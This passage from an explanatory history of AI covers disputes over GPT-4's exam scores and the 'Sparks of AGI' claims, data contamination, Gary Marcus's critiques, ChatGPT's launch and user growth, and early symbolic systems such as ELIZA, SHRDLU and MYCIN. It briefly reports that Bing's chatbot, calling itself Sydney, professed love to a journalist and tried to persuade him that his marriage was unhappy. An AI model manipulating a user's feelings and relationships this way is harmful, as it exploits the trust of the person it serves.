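Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates alone, about whom less information is public. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and took the mean, 287.6, from official figures. For the standard deviation, which sets the curve's width, he used the value that would produce New York's pass rate at its pass mark. On this curve, GPT-4 scored higher than about 62% of first-time candidates.

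GPT-4 ranked lower still among people who passed. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, so about 69% pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, which means it beat the 31% who failed plus another 31%, or about 45% of those who passed. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which matches his figure for a score of 300.) On the written half alone, it beat only about 15% of those who passed, and even that may be too high because the essay graders departed from the official procedure. The multiple-choice result held up, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of the questions correctly in 50 new runs, compared with 75.7% in the original test.

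GPT-3.5 also drops when compared with first-time candidates, to about the 2nd percentile, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 80 percentile points to 60, which is still very large. OpenAI had overstated GPT-4's standing among human candidates much more than it had overstated the rate of improvement. People who took the result to mean that GPT-4 was as good as a leading lawyer made a further mistake because, as Martínez notes, the exam's tasks differ from a lawyer's, and a model trained on a vast amount of legal text is in effect taking a closed-book exam as an open-book one.

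### Microsoft's "sparks"

Later that March, Microsoft researchers made a much bigger claim in a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 and called it an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, though definitions vary.

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work, explained the method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). He distrusted benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training, and because exams designed for people rely on things such as a memory that lasts from one day to the next. His team instead held long conversations with the model and gave it unusual tasks whose answers were unlikely to be online. He asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to code diagrams. It wrote a program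 that drew a crude but recognisable unicorn, with a horn, a tail and legs. He was sure nobody had put such a program online, and said further experiments confirmed that the model had not copied one.

Bubeck was also surprised. As a doctoral student ten or fifteen years earlier, he had guessed that computers would beat people at the board game Go by about 2020 and master language roughly twenty years later. He concluded that GPT-4 had real intelligence, though of a different kind from human intelligence.

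He was also open about failures. In one test the team gave GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which comes to 588, and asked it to change one digit so that the result changed in a particular way. To get 591, for example, a person might try the digits in turn and find that replacing the 7 with an 8 works. GPT-4 tended to name a digit without trying any. Once it had written the wrong digit, that digit became part of the text it was continuing, and it went on to generate a justification for the mistake. Bubeck concluded that it could not plan ahead, at least in problems like this.

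Some of his praise conflicts with OpenAI's results. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding", yet it ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on LeetCode, another programming site. He also compared its writing to that of some of the best authors, though he admitted he was no judge, and it had scored only 2 out of 5 on the AP English Literature exam. GPT-4 could produce ordinary code far faster than a person, which may be what he meant, but its coding skill was not superhuman in 2023.

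Critics soon objected. Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) quotes Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, as saying that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". ACM Queue compared the claim to cargo cults, in which Pacific islanders built imitation airstrips after the Second World War, hoping that supply planes would return. The planes had come because of the war. Similarly, text that looks like the product of intelligence may have been produced by something else.

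Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in *The Sparks of AGI?* that nothing could disprove the claim that GPT-4 was an "early" and "incomplete" AGI. If that counts, he asked, why not a calculator, or Apple's assistant Siri? He also objected that OpenAI had not revealed what GPT-4 was trained on, so outsiders could not check whether any task was really new to it.

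Both objections hold for the paper's headline, though its specific observations have held up better. The unicorn is better evidence than a benchmark score would have been, but outsiders had to take Bubeck's word that the model had not seen one. Bubeck also proposed a test that would leave no room for argument, which was to prove a theorem that no human could prove, such as the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-4 could not do anything like this, and he thought only that a later system plausibly might. He had overestimated GPT-4's skill at coding, but he described this limit correctly.

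### "Stochastic parrots"

The best-known argument that language models do not understand anything predates ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that a language model learns only which forms of words tend to go together. Meaning, in their view, depends on how words relate to the world and what a speaker intends, and neither is in the text. When a model writes a sensible paragraph, readers supply the sense, because they are used to assuming that someone means something by what they read. The paper called the model a "stochastic parrot" because it repeats pieces of its training text in combinations chosen by probability. The paper was mainly a warning about larger models, which also use more energy and absorb more of the prejudices in their training text.

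Commentators turned this into a claim about ability. The University of South Australia's *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?* describes the view that the models "simply recombine and duplicate data on which they have been trained". If this means that they can only copy or reshuffle familiar passages, it was already doubtful when GPT-4 appeared. Codex had solved programming problems written specifically to test it, and Minerva had handled altered versions of mathematics problems. One can still call such solutions recombinations of known ideas, but the same is true of most solutions people come up with.

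The claim about understanding is harder to settle, because no test score contradicts it. Hofstadter answered that a model's words have meaning if they track the world well enough. Bender and her colleagues would say that a system trained only on words has never had contact with the world, so it can track only other words. Their argument also applies less directly to newer systems. GPT-4 accepted pictures, and a program rewarded later models for correct answers during extra training, so these systems were no longer learning from the form of text alone.

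The paper's warning about users was right for the systems of 2023, which wrote just as fluently when they were wrong, so readers had little in the text to warn them. OpenAI itself wrote that GPT-4 invented facts and made reasoning errors, and advised great care where reliability mattered. People overestimated GPT-4 if they took its fluency as a sign of accuracy, but anyone who took its inventions as proof that language models could never reason underestimated the models that followed.

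### Had the models seen the questions?

A model trained on much of the internet may well have seen an exam's questions, and could then get a high mark without knowing the subject. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data. For each exam, it scored the model again without those problems and reported the lower of the two results. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. It had also deliberately included some of the practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions. GPT-4's score of 92% on GSM-8K therefore isn't directly comparable with the scores of models that had not been trained on those problems.

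BIG-bench shows how hard it is to keep test questions out of training data. Its makers put an identifying code in the files so that developers could find and exclude them. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 had memorized the code, which suggests that some of the files were in its training data anyway.

Searching for copied questions can miss cases where a model has seen the same problem in other words, or a discussion of the answer. The most striking evidence of memorization came from Codeforces, a programming site that regularly publishes new problems. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the site's easiest problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but a gap that wide suggests that GPT-4 relied a good deal on memory to solve old programming problems. Marcus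 added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' conversations, so a new question that a researcher tried on the model might end up in its training data.

Leaked questions made GPT-4 look better than it was on some tests, but they cannot explain later progress. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. Anyone who attributed the 2023 scores to leaks was wrong to expect that progress would stop on new questions.

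### Gary Marcus's lists of failures

Marcus tested the models himself and published what they got wrong. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critical account from early 2025, follows his lists over five years. In January 2020 he showed that GPT-2 failed easy problems, and he concluded that the field should consider investing in other approaches. By 2022 GPT-3 could solve most of those problems. He then drew up 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and a year later GPT-4 could solve most of them.

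In early 2025 Marcus tried ChatGPT again. He asked for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, then for a column of population densities. He also asked for a list of Canadian provinces with the number of vowels in each name. ChatGPT made mistakes, but Marcus had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. One of his critics put the questions to o1, a paid model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, but asked about US states instead of provinces in the vowel question. o1 listed all 50 states and made none of the errors Marcus had found.

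Counting letters had been a popular way to show chatbots' weaknesses. In 2023 Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* asked ChatGPT for ten six-letter words whose third letter is "k", and it made mistakes. Much of the difficulty arises because a model receives a common word as a single unit, called a token, so it must have memorised the spelling separately. A model can avoid the problem by writing a word out letter by letter before counting, and one that reasons at length has room to do so.

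The comparison with o1 was informal. The critic tried each question once or a few times and expected some figures in the table to still be wrong. Marcus's earlier lists were also public, so later models may have been trained on the questions and their correct answers. That might explain why they solved a few of the problems, but it hardly explains the steady improvement on kinds of task that nobody had listed.

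In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, psychologist Steven Pinker defended replacing old tests with harder ones. He argued that science does not settle a question with a single benchmark chosen in advance, and that better theories call for more sensitive tests. This is a good defence of the lists as research, and they accurately recorded what each model could not do. But Marcus also used them to predict that the approach itself was at fault, and such a prediction loses credibility when the next model of the same type solves most of the problems.

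Whether o1 was a model of the same type is disputed. Marcus had mainly argued against the idea that making models larger would be enough. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI after investments of about half a trillion dollars. The improvement in o1 came largely from additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and from letting it check its work. Marcus can fairly say that size alone did not produce this improvement, but his critic can fairly reply that o1 was still a language model and that Marcus had called for different approaches, not for better training of the existing one.

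Marcus was closer to right about unreliability. Both he and his critic thought that agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, did not yet work well in early 2025. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Errors mixed in with correct answers have lasted longer than any single item on his lists, partly because people who use free versions often get an older model. In a December 2025 interview, Marcus called language models useful but a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He still considered them unreliable in November 2026. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) cites as evidence studies that found companies getting little return on their spending. Poor returns can have many other causes, including high prices and slow changes in how people work, and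 Marcus acknowledges an argument that reliability is improving. He doubts that it will improve fast enough to repay the trillions that companies are investing, which is a different question from whether a model can do a particular task, such as counting the vowels in "Saskatchewan".

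## Why did the public notice only when ChatGPT was released?

By the time experts were arguing over GPT-4, millions of people had used a chatbot themselves and could join in. Few of them had tried GPT-3, which had been available to developers since 2020. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with four of the chatbot's makers, reports that OpenAI staff saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. Jan Leike, one of the four, said the model was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and John Schulman said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference. If they were right, a sudden gain in ability doesn't explain most of the change in public attention.

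### A release that OpenAI nearly cancelled

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team liked its conversational format and connected a similar one to GPT-3.5. Early testers were less keen. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that people weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the right training data. In autumn 2022 it shelved the general chatbot. Brockman told Forbes, in an interview that Willison quotes, that "none of us were that enamored by it."

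OpenAI reversed the decision in November, and accounts differ on why. In a New York Times column that the blogger Tony (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, Kevin Roose reported that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Forbes pointed to the expert chatbots, which had failed to catch on inside the company, and to the excitement over image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Staff told The Verge that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or something more polished, and that Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. These accounts could all be true, and none of them implies that anyone expected a hit.

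OpenAI's early evidence was discouraging. It had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no interest. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had the prototype, and Liam Fedus, one of its developers, recalled that roughly 10% of them (about five people) used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, but the team only later took this as a sign of lasting appeal.

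OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after staff learned they had to. It announced the release with a blog post and a tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and labelled ChatGPT a "research preview". In the post, OpenAI warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, was too wordy and could change its answer when a user rephrased the question.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2023) that many OpenAI employees did not realise ChatGPT had launched. According to one employee, some of those who knew had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge reported that in a poll on the company's internal messaging system, most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, and when someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The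 highest guess differs between the two accounts, which both rely on people's memories a year or more later. In both, nearly everyone guessed far too low, since ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected ChatGPT to get about a tenth of the attention it did. Leike was still puzzled in March and told Heaven, "we don't understand. We don't know." Leike's colleague Sandhini Agarwal suggested that people who work on the models every day forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. Roose's sources support her explanation. They said some employees had worried that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model would seem boring.

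### Price, format and training

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT was free. OpenAI offered GPT-3 mainly through a programming interface, which lets a developer's software send text to the model and receive the reply. Registered users could also type prompts on a page of OpenAI's website, but the company aimed that page at developers and charged for use beyond a free allowance. ChatGPT required only an account, even though it was expensive to run. Altman put the computing cost of an average conversation at "single-digit cents", and Roose estimated the total at millions of dollars a week.

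Price still matters to most users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story from December 2026, says ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users and that over 100 million, or about one in twelve, pay. Many of the rest would probably not have paid in 2022 just to find out what a chatbot could do. But a free chatbot could still fail, as BlenderBot did when Meta, the owner of Facebook, released it a few months before ChatGPT.

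The chat window made the model easier to use because people no longer had to find a prompt whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. They could ask a question, see what was wrong with the reply and ask again. Schulman thought this back-and-forth was part of the appeal. Conversations were also easy to share, and in the days after the launch he saw his Twitter feed fill with screenshots of ChatGPT.

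BlenderBot also had a chat window, and so did the prototype whose testers could not think what to say to it. The public launch alone may have solved that problem, because people could see what others did with ChatGPT and try something similar. In its first 24 hours, according to Kahn, a software engineer had it debug his code, a food blogger got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, and another engineer asked for the script of a *Seinfeld* episode. The fifty testers worked in private and could give each other few ideas, which may help explain why their reaction predicted the public's so poorly.

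OpenAI had also trained the model to give more helpful answers, using sample conversations and people's rankings of its replies. Fedus said the conversations had made a big difference. Leike thought users were responding to a system that talked with them and tried to help, and he called this "amazing progress" even though the underlying model was much the same. The strongest evidence that training was not the whole explanation is that the general public took no notice of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January 2022 after very similar training.

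ChatGPT probably needed both its training and its free chat window to become popular. InstructGPT had the same training but no free chat window, and it did not become popular. Neither did BlenderBot, which had a free chat window but was trained differently. These comparisons are rough, because BlenderBot also ran on a different model, which may have been worse, and OpenAI never marketed InstructGPT to the public.

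### The chatbots that other companies held back

Google had a conversational language model, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT appeared, but let outsiders try it only in limited demonstrations. Most people who knew of it had heard of it because of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 as part of his job. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that he believed it was sentient, or able to feel. Google replied that there was no evidence for this and plenty against it. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, after he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and spoken to a member of a congressional committee. Google later dismissed him.

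Five months before ChatGPT came out, news spread around the world that a chatbot's conversation had convinced an engineer it was sentient. Readers could not talk to the chatbot themselves, and interest passed. News of an impressive system was evidently not enough to cause a reaction like the one ChatGPT got that December.

Large companies had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes. Agarwal pointed out that even one factual error became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, included a false statement about a space telescope, and shares of Google's parent company fell about 8% in a day.

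Meta had been less cautious. In mid-November 2022 it released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, but took the public version down three days later because it generated false research. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI kept it online. One likely reason is that Meta had presented Galactica as a help to scientists, for whom a made-up reference is a serious fault, while OpenAI had offered ChatGPT as a free preview and listed its weaknesses. ChatGPT may also have been more accurate. Schulman said that it had been a bit more factual than other models in OpenAI's limited tests before the launch.

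Rivals' caution explains why people encountered OpenAI's chatbot first, but not why they liked it. It may also have made the change look more sudden, because several companies had similar technology and the public saw none of it until one of them released a product. Google reportedly declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT and opened Bard to users in March 2023. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* includes the judgement that ChatGPT's release probably pushed others to deploy their own models.

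### Crediting a fluent program with understanding

People tend to assume that a program understands what it writes if it writes fluently. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a simple 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some users confided in it. Bender and her colleagues had argued in the "stochastic parrots" paper that readers are used to fluent text coming from someone who means it.

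Lemoine's case shows that technical knowledge doesn't always stop people from believing a chatbot is sentient. Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life* quotes him as saying that, if he hadn't known LaMDA was a program, he would have thought it was a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. His main evidence was an "interview" with LaMDA. In Lemoine (2022), *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, he says that he and a collaborator combined several sessions and edited some of their own questions, but never LaMDA's answers.

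The wording of Lemoine's questions matters more than the editing. He told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. The reply was yes, which was a likely continuation of such a question whether or not the model felt anything. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reported that AI researchers almost unanimously rejected his conclusion. But the belief has spread since then, and a later note in *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) mentions many other people who have become convinced that chatbots are conscious.

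A second case followed in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and let a limited number of people test it. Roose talked to it for two hours. He brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot about its own. Its replies became more emotional. It said its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and it tried to persuade him that he was unhappy in his marriage. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five questions each because long sessions could confuse the model.

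As with LaMDA, the person's questions had set up a story and the model continued it. Unlike Lemoine, Roose wrote that he knew the program was not sentient, but the conversation had still disturbed him so much that he had trouble sleeping. People can react to a chatbot as if someone were there without believing it, so surveys of belief alone would miss part of the effect.

These episodes probably added to the alarm of early 2023, and the Bing conversation was widely reported just before GPT-4 came out. They are weaker evidence about ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users by the time of the Bing episode, and its training discouraged it from seeming like a person. Agarwal told Heaven that the people who ranked its answers had come to prefer ones in which it did not pretend to be something it wasn't, which encouraged it to introduce itself as a language model.

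People said they used ChatGPT mostly for ordinary purposes. In March 2023, 19% of Americans who had heard of it had used it for entertainment and 14% to learn something, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023). About one in ten of those with jobs had used it at work. Among people who had tried it, 35% found it very or extremely useful, 39% somewhat useful and 27% not very or not at all useful. Most users seem to have judged it as a tool, though its fluency may have raised the ratings of those who didn't check its answers.

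### How many people used it?

OpenAI published few user figures in the first months, so outsiders had to estimate them. In December 2022, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users. Altman thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth and asked him to delete the tweet, two people told Roose.

The best-known figure, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is one of these estimates. The bank UBS produced it using data from the web analytics company Similarweb, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. UBS also estimated 123 million, according to Wodecki (2023) in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*. Many later accounts, including Pew's, state the 100 million figure as fact.

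Roose's sources inside OpenAI gave a much lower number, just over 30 million users after two months. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered this far more reliable than Similarweb's data, which is inferred partly from people who have installed certain browser extensions. The estimates of daily use also conflict. The insiders counted about five million visits a day, but UBS estimated 13 million different visitors a day, which would require at least 13 million visits.

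Pew's poll, a rough check on these figures, found in mid-March that 14% of American adults, or about 36 million people, had used ChatGPT. Either use had grown very quickly since the end of January or the insiders' worldwide figure was too low. The poll cannot confirm the UBS figure either, because it counts anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, perhaps on a friend's account. Even the lowest estimate is hundreds of times higher than the best guess in the betting pool.

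Later figures come from OpenAI itself. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) reported Altman saying that weekly users had grown from 100 million in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the company had passed a billion active users by the end of July 2026, less than four years after the launch. In September, OpenAI announced that more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week, according to the Serbian report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026).

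Polls show a less dramatic public reaction to ChatGPT in 2023 than written accounts do. Pew surveyed 10,701 American adults from 13 to 19 March, the week GPT-4 came out, and found that 42% had heard nothing about ChatGPT and only 18% had heard a lot. Awareness was much higher among more educated people. About eight in ten people with a postgraduate degree had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less. Journalists and academics wrote most of the accounts of a public shock, and they belonged to the group most likely to have heard of ChatGPT.

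Use then rose every year. These are the shares of American adults who had used ChatGPT, from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026):

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 19% |

Pew reworded its question in 2026, so the last change is less certain than the others. The largest rises came after 2024, well after the first excitement. Other surveys found similar growth. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who had ever used a system such as ChatGPT rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The share who had heard of at least one such system rose from 78% to 90% over the same year, according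 to NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025).

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026 about nine in ten Americans had heard of chatbots, but only about half used one. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

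## How did rule-based AI work, and what expectations did it leave behind?

Programs that answer in English date from the 1960s. The early ones followed rules written by people rather than learning from text. They applied these rules to symbols, such as words or logical statements, that stood for things and facts. This approach, called symbolic AI, dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s. It produced some useful software and some very bad forecasts. It also convinced many researchers that a machine could not handle language until people had written knowledge of the world into it, a belief that language models later disproved.

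### Searching for a proof

"Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine," Herbert Simon announced in early 1956, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*. The machine was a program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in formal logic. Simon and Allen Newell had met at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit that supported the US Air Force. Their colleague Clifford Shaw had to fit the program into a very small computer memory, according to Haigh's 2023 column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM.

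Programs of this kind worked by search. Suppose a program has to prove C from the fact A and two rules, "if A then B" and "if B then C". It can work backwards from C. C follows from B, B follows from A, and A is a known fact, so the proof is complete. Real problems offer many possible steps at each point, and most of them don't lead to a solution. With ten choices at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps.

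Programmers therefore added heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps to try first. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the makers of a medical program, compares two ways of opening a safe with three dials. Trying every combination always works but is slow, while the heuristic of listening for the tumblers to drop is quick but may fail. Heuristics often worked on small problems. But when researchers applied the new mathematics of complexity to AI, they found that most of the field's central problems belonged to a class with no known method that stays fast as the problem grows.

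### ELIZA's templates

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), could hold a conversation with much simpler machinery. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans for keywords, finds "you" and tries the templates that its script attaches to that word. One template fits any sentence that has "you" somewhere before "me", and it splits this one into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reply rule puts "What makes you think I" before the third part and "you" after it, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle any other verb the same way, even a made-up one.

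If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA made an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. The program had only stored her earlier phrase to reuse when it found no keyword, but the reply seems uncannily attentive.

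Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought that users supplied the background knowledge and insight themselves, and he hoped that readers who saw the rules would stop being impressed.

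*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA to study how people come to treat such a program as intelligent, not to build a chatbot. Bernie Cosell's copy in Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers, spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It became so common that for about 50 years people believed the original had been in Lisp too. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding a printout of the original program in Weizenbaum's archives and getting it to run again.

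### Why language seemed to need knowledge

Templates didn't work for translation, which has to preserve what a sentence means. The US government funded much research on machine translation until 1966, when an expert committee reported that the research had failed. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, blamed the programs' lack of knowledge about their subject. In his example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". French has a masculine and a feminine word for "they", so a translator has to decide who "they" are. Grammar doesn't settle this, so a reader relies on knowing that councilmen are more likely to fear violence than to want a revolution.

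Another favourite example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". In the first sentence "flies" is a verb, and in the second it is part of the name of an insect. A program that looks only at the order of the words could equally conclude that insects called time flies are fond of an arrow. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* (2024), another of Haigh's columns, quotes the linguist Yorick Wilks's 1977 observation that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge. It therefore seemed that somebody would have to tell the program which of these insects exist.

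Winograd's own program, SHRDLU, was the most admired attempt to do this. Its world was a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids, a box and a robot hand. The program held a complete list of the objects and their positions, and it checked its reading of a sentence against that list. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" is ambiguous, because the pyramid might be on the block already or the block might be in the box already. Only the second reading matched the list, so SHRDLU moved the pyramid onto the block.

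It could also explain its actions. When it carried out a command, it broke the goal into smaller goals and stored them as a tree. When a user asked why it had cleared off a red cube, it looked one level up the tree and answered that it had done so to put the cube on a large green one. Further questions led up the tree to the stack it was building and finally to the answer "because you asked me to". It took 5 to 20 seconds per sentence.

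Researchers hoped the same techniques would work for language in general, but they did not. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) reports that Winograd later admitted to scripting the famous dialogue carefully and said the program was never reliable even with blocks. The column also quotes a 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich, which called the finding that "intelligence requires knowledge" one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years. Researchers therefore needed a way to get enough knowledge into a computer.

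### Expert systems

One answer was to choose a narrow subject and write down what its specialists knew. Programs built this way, called expert systems, have two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, mostly in the form "if these things are true, then conclude this", and the inference engine decides which rules to apply. Because the two were separate, the builders of a medical system could change its medical rules without rewriting the inference engine.

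MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. A chain of three rules shows how it reasoned. The second is MYCIN's Rule 27, as it appears in teaching slides from MIT, and the other two are simplified illustrations.

1. If the organism is probably *Bacteroides*, then consider a drug that works against *Bacteroides*.
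2. If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it is *Bacteroides*.
3. If the organism grew only in the sample kept without oxygen, then it is anaerobic.

The engine starts from its goal, choosing a drug, and works backwards, as in the proof of C above. Rule 1 depends on the organism's identity, so the engine searches for rules that could establish that and finds Rule 2. It prompts the doctor for the stain and the shape. Rule 3 can settle the point about oxygen, so the engine also prompts the doctor for how the samples grew. If all the answers fit, it concludes with a weight of 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*, and it can then apply Rule 1.

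The engine went on to try every other rule that bore on the organism's identity. When two rules supported the same conclusion, it multiplied the second weight by the doubt remaining after the first, then added the result to the first weight. Two rules weighted 0.7 therefore gave 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.91. The weights came from specialists' judgement, not from counts of patients, although they looked like probabilities.

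MYCIN did well in a blind test that Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) reported in the medical journal JAMA. Eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. Each prescriber received 80 verdicts, so MYCIN beat the best of the five by 52 acceptable verdicts to 50. On this one task, MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford specialists, though the judges often disagreed with every prescriber.

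XCON had more effect outside the laboratory. It turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into a full list of parts and a plan for assembling them. It ran its rules forwards, from the order to the finished plan, and its first version had only 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

The other answer was to write everything down. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the early 1980s, was meant to hold the everyday knowledge that an encyclopedia takes for granted. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of facts would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the project received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from the industrial consortium MCC. Four hundred people would have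 completed 2,000 person-years in five years, so these figures probably describe the whole consortium.

Cyc never became able to educate itself, partly because its builders could not make so many facts consistent with each other. The project moved to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules, which the company still licenses.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, the belief that language needs encoded knowledge was still strong enough that Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, built a test on it. He modeled the problems on Winograd's sentence about the councilmen. Each problem, called a schema, is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known schema, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers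 to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

The examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random. For example, a program that always chooses the nearest noun is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 95%.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), expected that a large collection of English text "would likely not help much". They thought the most promising approach was to represent knowledge explicitly and reason with it, though they added that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". Douglas Hofstadter was more doubtful about the test itself, and warned Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem and learn nothing about understanding.

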